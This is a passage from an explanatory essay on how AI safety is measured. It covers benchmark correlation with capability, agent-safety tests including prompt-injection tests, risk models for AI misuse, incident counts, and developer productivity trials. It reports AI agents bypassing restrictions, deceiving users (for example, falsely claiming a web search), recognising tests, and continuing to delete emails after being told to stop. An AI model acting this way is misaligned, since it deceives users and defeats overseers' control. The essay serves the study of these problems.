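Two developers, Ash and Birch, each announce a model that scores 75 on test A, eight points above the old record. Ash's model has a capability of 7. The line predicts 40 + 5 × 7 = 75, so capability accounts for the whole gain. Birch's model has a capability of 5, for which the line predicts 65. It scores ten points above that prediction, and safety work is a plausible reason. The prediction for Ash's model is less certain, because no earlier model had a capability above 5 and the relationship may not stay linear beyond that point. Predictions for the most capable new models usually have this uncertainty.

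The differences from the lines also help show whether two tests have anything in common besides capability. Scores on A and B correlate at 0.95, but the differences don't correlate at all. Multiplying them row by row and adding the products gives −2 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 0. The correlation between the differences is called the partial correlation of A and B, controlling for capability. A value of 0 means capability explains all the agreement between the tests. If models that beat the line on A also tended to beat it on B, the partial correlation would be positive, and the tests might share something specific to safety.

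How much scores rise with capability matters too, as the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out under adamk and colleagues' essay. If scores rose only from 90.1 to 90.5 across all five models, the correlation with capability could be perfect, but the 0.4-point gain would be too small to advertise. Adamk agreed that such a benchmark would be hard to use for safetywashing, because a method that really worked would stand out.

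### When the correlation itself misleads

More capable models have also tended to come out later, when developers had better safety methods. Another commenter, shash42, observed that this could make capability and safety correlate even if neither affected the other. The correlation would then reflect how the industry has developed more than it reflects the benchmark. For example, if developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. Adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, and suggested comparing only models trained in the same way.

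The results for base models offer a partial check, because these models have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Their TruthfulQA scores still correlate with capability at 0.70, so refusal training can't explain that correlation. Jailbreak resistance has a strong negative correlation with capability among base models (−0.79) but a weak one among chat models (−0.31). Safety training may have offset part of the danger that came with capability. If so, the weak correlation among chat models does not mean that capability has little effect on jailbreak resistance, since it could combine two large, opposing effects.

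*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). Differences between models and between languages produced nearly all of this correlation, which was −0.03 once the analysis removed the average for each model and each language. A model was therefore no harder to attack in the languages where its MMLU score was unusually high. Capability may still have an effect, since some of the differences between models may well be differences in capability.

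The capability score is also confounded with release date. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance on a newer set of benchmarks, and that scores on these benchmarks rose together, and steeply, with release date. Either one general ability or several separate abilities that improved over the same years would produce that pattern.

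Another objection is that safety which comes from capability is still safety. If a better model repeats fewer medical myths, it misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a problem scaling will solve anyway needs less of a safety researcher's time. Whether to subtract the effect of capability therefore depends on what the metric is for. The raw score can be used to track whether models are becoming less harmful, but researchers and funders who want to know whether safety research is working need to know what would have happened without it.

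Raw safety scores can still mislead readers about harm. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) studied models that plan tasks for robots. Across 18 open models, the larger ones produced safe plans more often, mainly because more of their plans were workable. The safety rate rose 0.45 times as fast as the workable share. A separate measure of how safely the plans were constructed rose only 0.17 times as fast as the workable share and stayed between 38% and 57% at every model size. If half of workable plans are safe and the workable share rises from 40% to 90%, the share of all plans that are workable and safe rises from 20% to 45%, and so does the share that are workable and dangerous.

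A high correlation may also mean that the test misses the part of the property that matters. Many alignment researchers worry about systems whose skills carry over to new situations while their goals do not. Greater capability would not fix this problem, and a test that every capable model does well on would not reveal it. A more capable model may also score better because it detects that it is being tested.

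Low correlations are even easier to misread. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero with capability, and Ren and colleagues say that a low figure doesn't make a benchmark good. With 26 models, the figures are also imprecise. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.40, the paper's cut-off for "low", would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The CrowS-Pairs correlations, −0.32 among base models and 0.29 among chat models, may be little more than noise.

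*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Comparing individual models can be more convincing than a coefficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but one of the worst safety results, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, did much better than most on safety. LMArena is an odd choice of capability measure, though, because it is the current name of Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classified as a test of alignment and found to correlate with capability at 0.62.

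### The 2026 audit of agent-safety tests

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on any one safety score. They ran four tests on up to 22 models that nine organisations released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the actions were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo check whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm checks whether it carries out harmful tasks. R-Judge gave usable results for 21 models, InjecAgent for 22, AgentHarm for 19 and AgentDojo for only five, too few to estimate anything. Eighteen models had results on all of the other three tests. The researchers measured capability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

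As with calibration, whether R-Judge scores rose with capability depended on the scoring rule. Their correlation with MMLU was 0.76 under F1, the official rule, and 0.71 under balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that a model labels correctly. It was only 0.16 under specificity, the share of safe records labeled correctly. On this point, the 2026 results agree with the 2024 study, which used different models and a different kind of test.

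The official rule has a more basic defect. F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would catch all of them, so its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.527. Its F1 would be 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Controlling for capability would not have revealed this flaw in the F1 score.

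Wang and colleagues also report in their audit that a small sample misled them. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting that models that judged well tended to behave badly. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU likewise fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. Ren and colleagues had larger samples but gave no intervals for most of their correlations, and some of their weaker findings might not hold up under a similar check.

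The three tests ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly weak model, had the best score on AgentHarm and the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it labeled almost everything unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so incompetence can raise a model's score. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) had already found no evidence of agreement among four such tests on 12 newer models.

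Tests of chatbots show the same disagreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, compared with the 71% to 78% that Ren and colleagues found for capability. The main factor was strictness of refusal, with HarmBench at one end and a test of needless refusals at the other. TruthfulQA belonged to a second factor that was almost unrelated to the first. Removing capability from a set of safety scores therefore does not leave a single measure of safety, and averaging what remains would mix largely unrelated properties.

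Wang and colleagues next compared each test with three measures of behaviour from outside the four benchmarks: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. In the table below, the capability column gives plain rank correlations, and the other columns give partial rank correlations that control for capability.

| Outside measure | Capability | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
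|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 | −0.09 | +0.16 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | −0.11 | +0.21 | +0.72 |

Capability predicted task success, and none of the safety scores detectably improved the prediction. This result is too weak to establish that safety scores are unrelated to usefulness after controlling for capability. The 95% interval for AgentHarm ran from −0.79 to +0.23, and with samples of this size the study had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.62 or more. Most of the results for blackmail and jailbreaks are equally inconclusive.

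The exception is the partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Models that refused harmful tasks more than their capability would suggest also tended to resist jailbreaks. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but is only weak evidence about safety in general. The result also depends on which models completed AgentHarm. If the two that did not had both been very safe, the interval would include zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

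The researchers then added newer models, for a total of about 40. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Neither change is statistically significant, since both intervals include zero. In the 2024 study, the correlation for jailbreak resistance was between −0.28 and −0.43 for chat models. That study used different attacks, but a shift from negative to positive is what one would expect from shash42's objection if developers had since put more safety work into their most capable models.

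The main correction to the 2024 finding is that a benchmark's correlation with capability can change with the set of models tested. The audit didn't rerun tests such as TruthfulQA and ETHICS, so it doesn't contradict the high correlations reported for them. It also controls for less than the 2024 method did, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, whereas an agent needs to plan and use tools. The adjusted scores therefore probably still reflect some capability.

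Models with nearly the same capability could still have very different safety scores in the blackmail and leak scenarios: 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. The correlation between capability and safety also varied by developer. More capable models avoided blackmail and leaks more often at Anthropic (+0.71) and OpenAI (+0.59), but less often at Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00). With only four to eight models per developer, none of these correlations is reliable alone, and the audit can't show what the developers did differently. Still, a correlation across all the models depends heavily on which developers are in the sample.

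## Measuring harm and risk instead of test performance

Since safety tests disagree about which models are safe, some researchers think the field should rely less on them and measure harm itself. Whether an AI system injures or defrauds anyone depends on the model, but also on how many people use it, what they want from it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model that answers 1% of dangerous requests could do much more harm if millions of people send such requests than if only a few do. On this view, a safety metric should either count the harm that occurs or estimate it with a risk model, which multiplies the chance of a bad event by the damage it would cause. Safety engineers already work this way. Standards for industrial safety equipment, for example, state the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous failure.

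### What 210 benchmarks leave out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compared AI safety tests with this engineering practice. They collected 210 benchmarks and coded each by hand for which risks it tests for, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how that measure relates to the real world.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 use prompts fixed in advance to test for risks that people already understand. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger known kinds of failure, and only two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. Most of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate, which counts a rude remark the same as instructions for a weapon if a benchmark tests for both. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy.

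Only 79 benchmarks, or 38%, ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without such grounding, it is hard to say what a difference between two scores means. For example, nobody has shown that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 halves the harm to users. MEDFAIR, a test of medical AI, does tie its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance. The 38% is approximate, since Yu and colleagues treat their hand counts as indicative. It also describes how designers justified their measures, and a measure taken from a regulation can still fail to track harm.

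Yu and colleagues call the underlying problem a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Suppose the desired outcome is fewer suicides among chatbot users. A designer first replaces that outcome with a set of prompts from imaginary users in distress, then replaces the model's answers with a number, such as the share that mention a helpline. The score could rise because models add a helpline number to every answer, even if this has no effect on what users do. The prompts also miss much of real use, since in 68% of the benchmarks the model answers a single message, whereas real users may talk to a chatbot for weeks.

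Yu and colleagues end the review with ten recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should state which risks a benchmark leaves out (34% do so now), search for failures that nobody has listed, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. They should weight results by how common each kind of request is in real use, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. They should also say which harm they mean and whose values define it, record the exact versions of models and judges, check test cases against real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with the people the harm affects.

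Yu and colleagues advise treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, but the rate can be a lower bound only for requests like those in the test. The failure rate across all uses will usually be much lower, because most people never send such requests.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues' own method for weighting results shows how large that difference can be. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries in the same category. The refusal rates below are for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and the query shares come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

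| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(Yu and colleagues report different results for the last two rows, but those do not follow from their formula.) The model refuses requests in the violence category least often, but once the categories are weighted by use, sexual content produces about six times as many unrefused requests as violence. The calculation assumes that real queries in a category resemble the benchmark's, which they may not. It also leaves out severity, although one answered question about suicide methods could do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories.

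Exposure can also dominate the result. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and combined its scores with estimates of how many teenagers use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell short in 12.5% of cases. The gap arises because the calculation assumes that OpenAI's product accounts for 59% of use and Anthropic's for 3%. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about a third lower than Claude Sonnet 5's, based on the published figures. A regulator with time to inspect one company should probably start with OpenAI, but the factor of 14 doesn't help a parent choose a chatbot.

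### The expected-harm model

A fuller risk model also includes what would have happened without AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one for misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). For each pathway j they need the number of attempts per year N, the probability P that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm h per success. The harm that AI adds is

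Σⱼ [(Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ with AI) − (Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ without AI)].

Take ransomware attacks on small firms in one region, with invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1,000,000 | $2,250,000 |

AI adds $1.25 million a year. The extra attempts alone would add $500,000, and so would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $250,000 arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. If an analyst skipped the subtraction, they would also attribute to AI the $1 million of crime that took place without it. To get a total, the analyst would repeat the calculation for phishing and every other pathway and add up the results.

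Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, which lets any customer's software use the model. Limiting access to vetted customers should bring it below 1, while publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can push it above 1, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If vetting cut the factor to 0.1, the ransomware pathway would add $125,000 instead of $1.25 million. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on how it is released, and a score for the model alone can't reflect that.

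### Guesses in the cyber estimate

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even this baseline depends heavily on which losses one counts. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The model's estimate of the added harm from public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 with strong hacking skills, is about $68 billion a year.

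Anterola and colleagues describe all the parameter values behind that figure as "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting guesses, so it should not be read as a forecast. They hope to replace these guesses with incident data, audits and structured surveys of experts. They divided the baseline among ten pathways so that the parts would add up to $500 billion. They also assumed that AI does not help defenders, although about 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders offset all of that 73%, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

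The only numerical conclusion they emphasize is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, a threshold taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. This conclusion holds even if cybercrime's baseline cost is only $100 billion, in which case the added harm would be about $14 billion. But changing the baseline does not test their guesses about how much AI increases attacks. The comparison with the law is also loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

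The minimum standard they propose for cyber safeguards again depends on a test result, not on the dollar figures. A model would trigger it by completing a whole simulated attack on a company network. The risk model is still useful for explaining why that result should matter and what an auditor would have to check. For example, access restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm under $1 billion, and nobody has shown that existing restrictions do so.

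### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not give a number, because they find the evidence too thin to support a minimum threshold. A biological attack has several stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it, and all of them must succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If three stages have chances of 50%, 50% and 1%, the attack has a 0.25% chance. An AI system that made the first two stages certain would raise that to 1%, and further help with those stages could not raise it any higher. They think physical and hands-on work limits attackers in this way at present, although laboratory automation may be weakening this limit.

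Some stages are easier than they look because they have alternative routes. An attacker with two independent ways to obtain an agent, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 19% chance overall (1 − 0.9²). Experts disagree about whether the hard stages have such alternatives.

In cyber, researchers can compare many of their guesses with breach reports and simulated attacks. But sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so there is no record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that could make up for this, one that covers every stage, still separates the best models and has outside validation, but they found none. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. They measured uplift, the gain in performance from having the model's help, at 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times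 for Claude Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, and outsiders can't repeat them. For AI that automates AI research, the third risk in the paper, Anterola and colleagues track the pace of AI progress instead of trying to model harm.

### Counting incidents

Harm that has already happened should be easier to measure. The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, records cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers cases automatically from news in many languages, counts far more, with a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

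A rising count does not establish that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. In this invented example, reported incidents rise by half.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Uses of AI products | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Share of incidents that get reported | 20% | 30% |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
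| Actual incidents per million uses | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reported rate fell by a quarter because use doubled. Better reporting accounts for the whole rise in the count, so the true number of incidents did not change and the true rate halved. If reporting had worsened instead, with only 10% of incidents reported in the second year, the same 300 reports would have meant 3,000 incidents and a rate of 1.5 per million. A reader who saw only the first row could not tell which case had occurred.

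A developer checking whether a product has improved needs the rate of harm per use, while a government that has to pay for the damage needs the total, which can grow even as every product gets safer. A "use" is also an inconsistent unit, since one may be a question about a recipe and another may be an agent working for hours with access to a bank account.

The real figures for 2025 leave these possibilities open. Reported incidents rose 55% that year, so if use grew by more than that, reported incidents per use fell. A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey doesn't depend on news coverage, because it asks organisations directly. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said they had experienced an AI incident, but among those that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. That is mild evidence of a real increase, though companies that start looking for incidents will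 also find more.

### How editors shape the count

The database's records show how searching affects its counts. Its editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton's summary for those months, and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters in the later batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. Fake videos around an election in Kosovo had prompted him to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and most of them would probably be missing if he had searched another country's press instead.

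For the same reason, the dates of entries are not a reliable guide to trends. The May to July batch includes a February 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts. Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years keep changing as editors add old cases, and that the database is skewed towards English-language media and prominent events.

Each entry also counts as one incident, however severe the harm. A delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter is one incident, and so is a deadly American strike on an Iranian school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Weighting incidents by severity would help if raters agreed on how severe each one was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts separately rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,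 a level researchers usually call "fair". The pilot was small, but it suggests that a severity-weighted index could change simply because a different person rated the incidents.

Collecting incidents automatically avoids relying on an editor's choices but creates other problems. The OECD's site lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. On 12 September 2026, it logged two hazards for the same news, a call by AI executives to slow down development. The site also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. But that share depends on how much journalists write about AI, so more stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

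### How often deployed products misbehave

Developers can do better than the press on both counts, because they know how much people use their products and can search the records for failures. OpenAI has done this with the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a model reviewed tens of millions of records of the agents' work, and the most common kinds of bad behaviour, such as bypassing restrictions and deceiving the user, each affected less than 1% of traffic. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported and others they had missed. Even a rate this low can mean a lot of misbehaviour, since 1% of 20 million sessions is 200,000.

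OpenAI also tries to predict such rates before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off before a reply, and have the new model write that reply. They then search the replies for misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they run the same measurement on real traffic to check their estimates. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance, according to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*.

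The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, where a rate changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that models recognised the standard tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time. This is strong evidence for using real conversations to track whether a product is becoming safer, although it comes from the company that built both the models and the method.

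Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they may be able to estimate failure rates from public ones. OpenAI found that rates measured on the public WildChat conversations also predicted rates in its products, across behaviours whose frequency differed by a factor of 10,000. For 95% of the predictions, the true rate was within a factor of about 11, so a prediction of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000. That is precise enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to show that a failure has become 20% less frequent.

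A judge's errors can distort any attack success rate, and they matter even more when the behaviour is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive and the monitor catches it but wrongly flags one honest response in 1,000, the reported rate will be 11 times the true one. Prevalence rates also don't measure harm directly. The Decoder describes a model that used its browser as a calculator and told users that it had run a web search. This was a lie, and OpenAI was right to count it, but it may not have hurt anyone.

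### Harms that have left no record

The main objection to measuring harm in the world is that the worst harms are rare or have never happened. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance p every year. The probability of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out an annual risk of one in four, and records of today's AI systems are shorter than that. Older data also becomes less relevant to current risk as the systems change.

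Common harms are a poor guide to rare ones. If 1,000 small frauds a year cost $10,000 each, and an attack with a 1% yearly chance would cost $10 billion, the expected yearly harm is $10 million from the frauds and $100 million from the attack. A safeguard that stops half the frauds would halve the incident count but reduce total expected harm by less than 5%.

Harm data also arrive late, because someone has to suffer the harm, notice that AI was involved and report it. The earthquake alerts case took three years to reach the database. A developer deciding whether to release a model next week can't wait that long, and the model may be out of use by the time the data exist.

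One option is to count near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. They are more frequent than disasters and come earlier. The AI Incident Database already accepts them, and one recent entry describes an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails while the researcher was telling it to stop. MIT points to aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, where incident reporting has led to major safety improvements. Those industries also had accidents to learn from, so they could find out which near misses tended to come before a disaster. AI has no such record for its worst feared harms. Near misses can help engineers find faults, but engineers can't yet use them to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. The counts also depend on people disclosing near misses, which terrorists whose plans fail will not do.

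The other reply is expert elicitation. Specialists on a panel estimate each quantity in a risk model, usually with a range, and revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons. Anterola and colleagues consider this essential for biology. They recommend including weapons experts and people who work on biological defence, training panel members to judge their own uncertainty, and estimating each stage of an attack separately. Analysts could then run the model thousands of times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, and report a spread of outcomes instead of one number.

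This makes the guesses explicit and lets people argue about the specific stage where they disagree. Decision-makers can also use the estimates before anyone has been harmed, which isn't possible with incident data. But the members of a panel may share a mistaken assumption, and in biology there is no series of past attacks that could expose it. Anterola and colleagues accept that elicitation can sharpen such estimates but say that "nothing can validate them" against attacks that have never happened.

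## Test results against results in software development, laboratories and markets

Unlike biological attacks, software development produces results every day that researchers can count. Researchers can also count what people achieve in laboratories and what consumers buy. Comparing these results with test scores shows how much of a model's measured ability people can use in practice. This matters for safety because some feared harms, such as a novice making a pathogen, depend on what people accomplish with AI outside a test.

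Suppose a test gives a model a faulty date function, and a program checks whether the repaired function returns twenty correct dates. The task is fixed and the specification is clear. In a company, the same fault might first appear as a customer's complaint about a late invoice. Somebody has to trace it to the function, decide whether to repair or replace it, get a colleague to approve the change, and maintain the code for years. Developers also adapt to their tools, and may use AI to take on work they would otherwise have left undone. Whether the repair earns the company anything also depends on the market, including the product's price, how customers find it and what competitors offer.

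An agent's success rate can depend on the length of the interaction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents completed 40% to 50% of short web tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came in the middle of a long interaction.

### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

Early experiments with AI coding tools found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a web server as quickly as possible. Those given GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that a very basic server is not typical work and that the model's training data probably included many like it.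 Other researchers had counted lines of code or finished changes in real projects and found increases of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for example if it writes longer code or splits one change into several.

Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers, who listed real tasks in open-source projects they regularly worked on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The measure was

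S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI than without it (S = +19%), with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The true slowdown may have been slight, but the result contradicts the developers' forecast that AI would save 24% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

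The slowdown is now a historical result, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. People who know a project that well probably gain less from an assistant. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

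The developers' mistaken belief that they had worked faster still matters because surveys depend on such beliefs. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Asking about value avoids one problem with asking about speed. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour instead of 20, the speedup is 20-fold, but the researcher has not saved 19 hours if they would never have spent 20 hours on the tool.

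### Developers and tasks missing from the 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating how much AI helps.

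The main reason is that more developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no. The developers who refused were probably the ones who expected AI to help them most. The ten returning developers are therefore not a fair sample of the original 16, and the change from +19% to −18% does not reliably measure how much the tools improved.

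Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had eight tasks that take two hours either way and two like the ones this developer described, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, or by 64%. If the developer withheld the two long tasks, the remaining eight would show no speedup. Randomisation can't correct for this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

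Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. It also thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

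*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much selection might matter. It found a speedup of about 6% overall, and between 5% and 25% depending on the developers and tasks. Under deliberately generous assumptions about which developers and tasks were missing, the estimated speedup was about 20%. Such adjustments can give more weight to the AI enthusiasts who stayed, but the people and tasks that never entered the trial may differ from any in the data.

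### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests on the code. In real projects, a developer submits a solution as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before adding it to the main code. They may reject code that passes every test.

To see how often this happens, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 pull requests by AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers disagree with one another, so part of any gap between their decisions and the grader's results is noise.

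METR adjusted for the noise by dividing the approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions approved would score 50%. Maintainers' scores were then about 24 percentage points below the grader's, compared with 35 before the adjustment. Roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment is correct if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good solutions and never approve a bad one. If they sometimes approve bad ones, it makes the models look better than they are.

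Some rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. The models were also at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the gap may have changed since.

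METR also found that approval by maintainers was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This finding is much weaker. When the analysis included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

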